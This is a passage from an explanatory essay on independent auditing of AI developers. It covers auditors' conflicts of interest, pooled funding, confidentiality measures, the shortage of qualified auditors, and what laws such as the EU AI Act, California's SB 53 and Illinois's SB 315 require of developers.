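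Accenture's connection to Anthropic goes beyond the fee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's Claude Code. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that independent evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers. Accenture appears to fail that condition. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so a damaging report on Anthropic could hurt Accenture's own sales.

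Other fields often limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from a single client, commonly to 10% or 15%. Accenture is so large that it could probably meet such a limit easily, but a small research group with an annual income of $5 million would exceed it with one $1 million audit, which would make up 20% of its income. The limit helps prevent an auditor from depending on a client's fees to survive, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest when an auditor also sells the client's product.

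Making the fee independent of the result is not enough either. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor may still expect future work, or continued access, to depend on favourable findings. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026. (Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the paper.)

METR avoids the fee problem by using its own funding, and was in talks to join the work at Anthropic under that arrangement. It takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also needs developers to give it access, and a developer that dislikes one report can decline to arrange another.

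Goodfire has a different kind of tie to OpenAI. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but thezvi thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so the work may well improve OpenAI's models without telling outsiders much.

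Developers could pay into a pooled fund and let an independent body choose the auditor. At $1 million each, yearly AAL-2 audits of the twelve developers that published safety frameworks after Seoul would cost $12 million. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest at least $400 million a year on average, so a pooled fund is affordable, although developers would have to give up choosing their own auditors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supports embedded evaluators but has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, which a badly designed fund could do.

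### Keeping secrets

Developers worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA. The worry is legitimate because the same few organisations assess several competitors, and someone who has seen how one company trains its models will still know it when they visit the next. An evaluator's laptop with internal code on it would also be a good target for a thief, so careless access could damage the security that the audit is supposed to check.

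Other industries have ways to let outsiders study confidential information while protecting it. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may study confidential documents in a closed environment while staying out of decisions where that information would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing an audit so that no single auditor sees everything, and adding confidentiality agreements and penalties for leaks. The escorts and company devices in METR and Redwood's pilot serve the same purpose.

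These measures justify controlling where auditors work and what they take away, but not letting the developer decide which employees may speak. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. An auditor who asks for the list of people with access to the weights and doesn't get it should report the export claim as unsupported rather than omit it.

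Developers also want time to repair weaknesses before anyone publishes them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that this was among the seven principles OpenAI issued in September. Publishing an unrepaired weakness would help attackers more than customers, so some delay is sensible. But the delay should have a fixed limit, and the auditor should test the repair before describing the weakness as resolved.

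### Too few auditors

More money won't quickly increase the number of people who understand both AI models and the security of large companies. Many of these people have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and want a waiting period when people move between developers and auditors. If these rules would exclude too many experts, they would let a developer's recent employees work on a narrow technical part of an audit under someone else's direction.

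Apollo's assignment at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or 24 person-months, to study one kind of misbehaviour. The same study at twelve developers would take 288 person-months, or 24 people working full-time for a year. Examining passwords, suppliers, buildings and incident response would take more work. Security firms already have specialists in most of these subjects, so a lead auditor could hire them for parts of the audit. Someone would still have to make sure the AI tests and the ordinary security tests left no gap between them.

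AI could do some of the reading, but someone would need to check its work for errors. The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. An AI summary of why staff ignored an alert is harder to verify than a program that matches 812 transfers to 800 approvals.

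### What laws and commitments require

Most of the rules so far make developers describe their security practice, and fewer make them let an outsider test it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Signatories of the accompanying Code of Practice commit to naming the kinds of attackers their security should stop, including insiders, and to adopting safeguards that can stop them. Test results alone could not satisfy these commitments, because a model's scores don't show who can access its weights. The European Commission can also request documents and information from a developer, including records that benchmarks don't cover, but the reply is still the developer's own account until someone checks it.

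California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights, respond to serious incidents and use outside assessors. A developer that published only benchmark scores would not comply. But the law doesn't require an independent audit, so a developer can comply without letting any outsider examine the controls it describes. The main protection is that the law prohibits developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Test results alone would not satisfy New York's RAISE Act either. It takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

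Two other California bills concern the auditors and certifiers themselves. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some legal protection. Each body's standards would have determined whether test results were sufficient, which is a weakness if developers can choose the most lenient body. AB 1405, as proposed the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. A model's score could not satisfy these requirements because they apply to auditors.

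Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. A developer can't meet an audit requirement by submitting its own test results, although an auditor may use them as evidence. Annual audits suit the parts of a security programme that change slowly, such as governance, but a flaw in the controls on access to the weights could appear and disappear between audits. The audits' value will also depend on the access auditors get. If they see only documents and interview a few managers, the audits could reach only AAL-1.

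OpenAI says that under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. It presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. A developer's own benchmark scores would not be independent, but an outside firm's test of a single content filter might count, because OpenAI's description doesn't specify how much the assessor must see or for how long.
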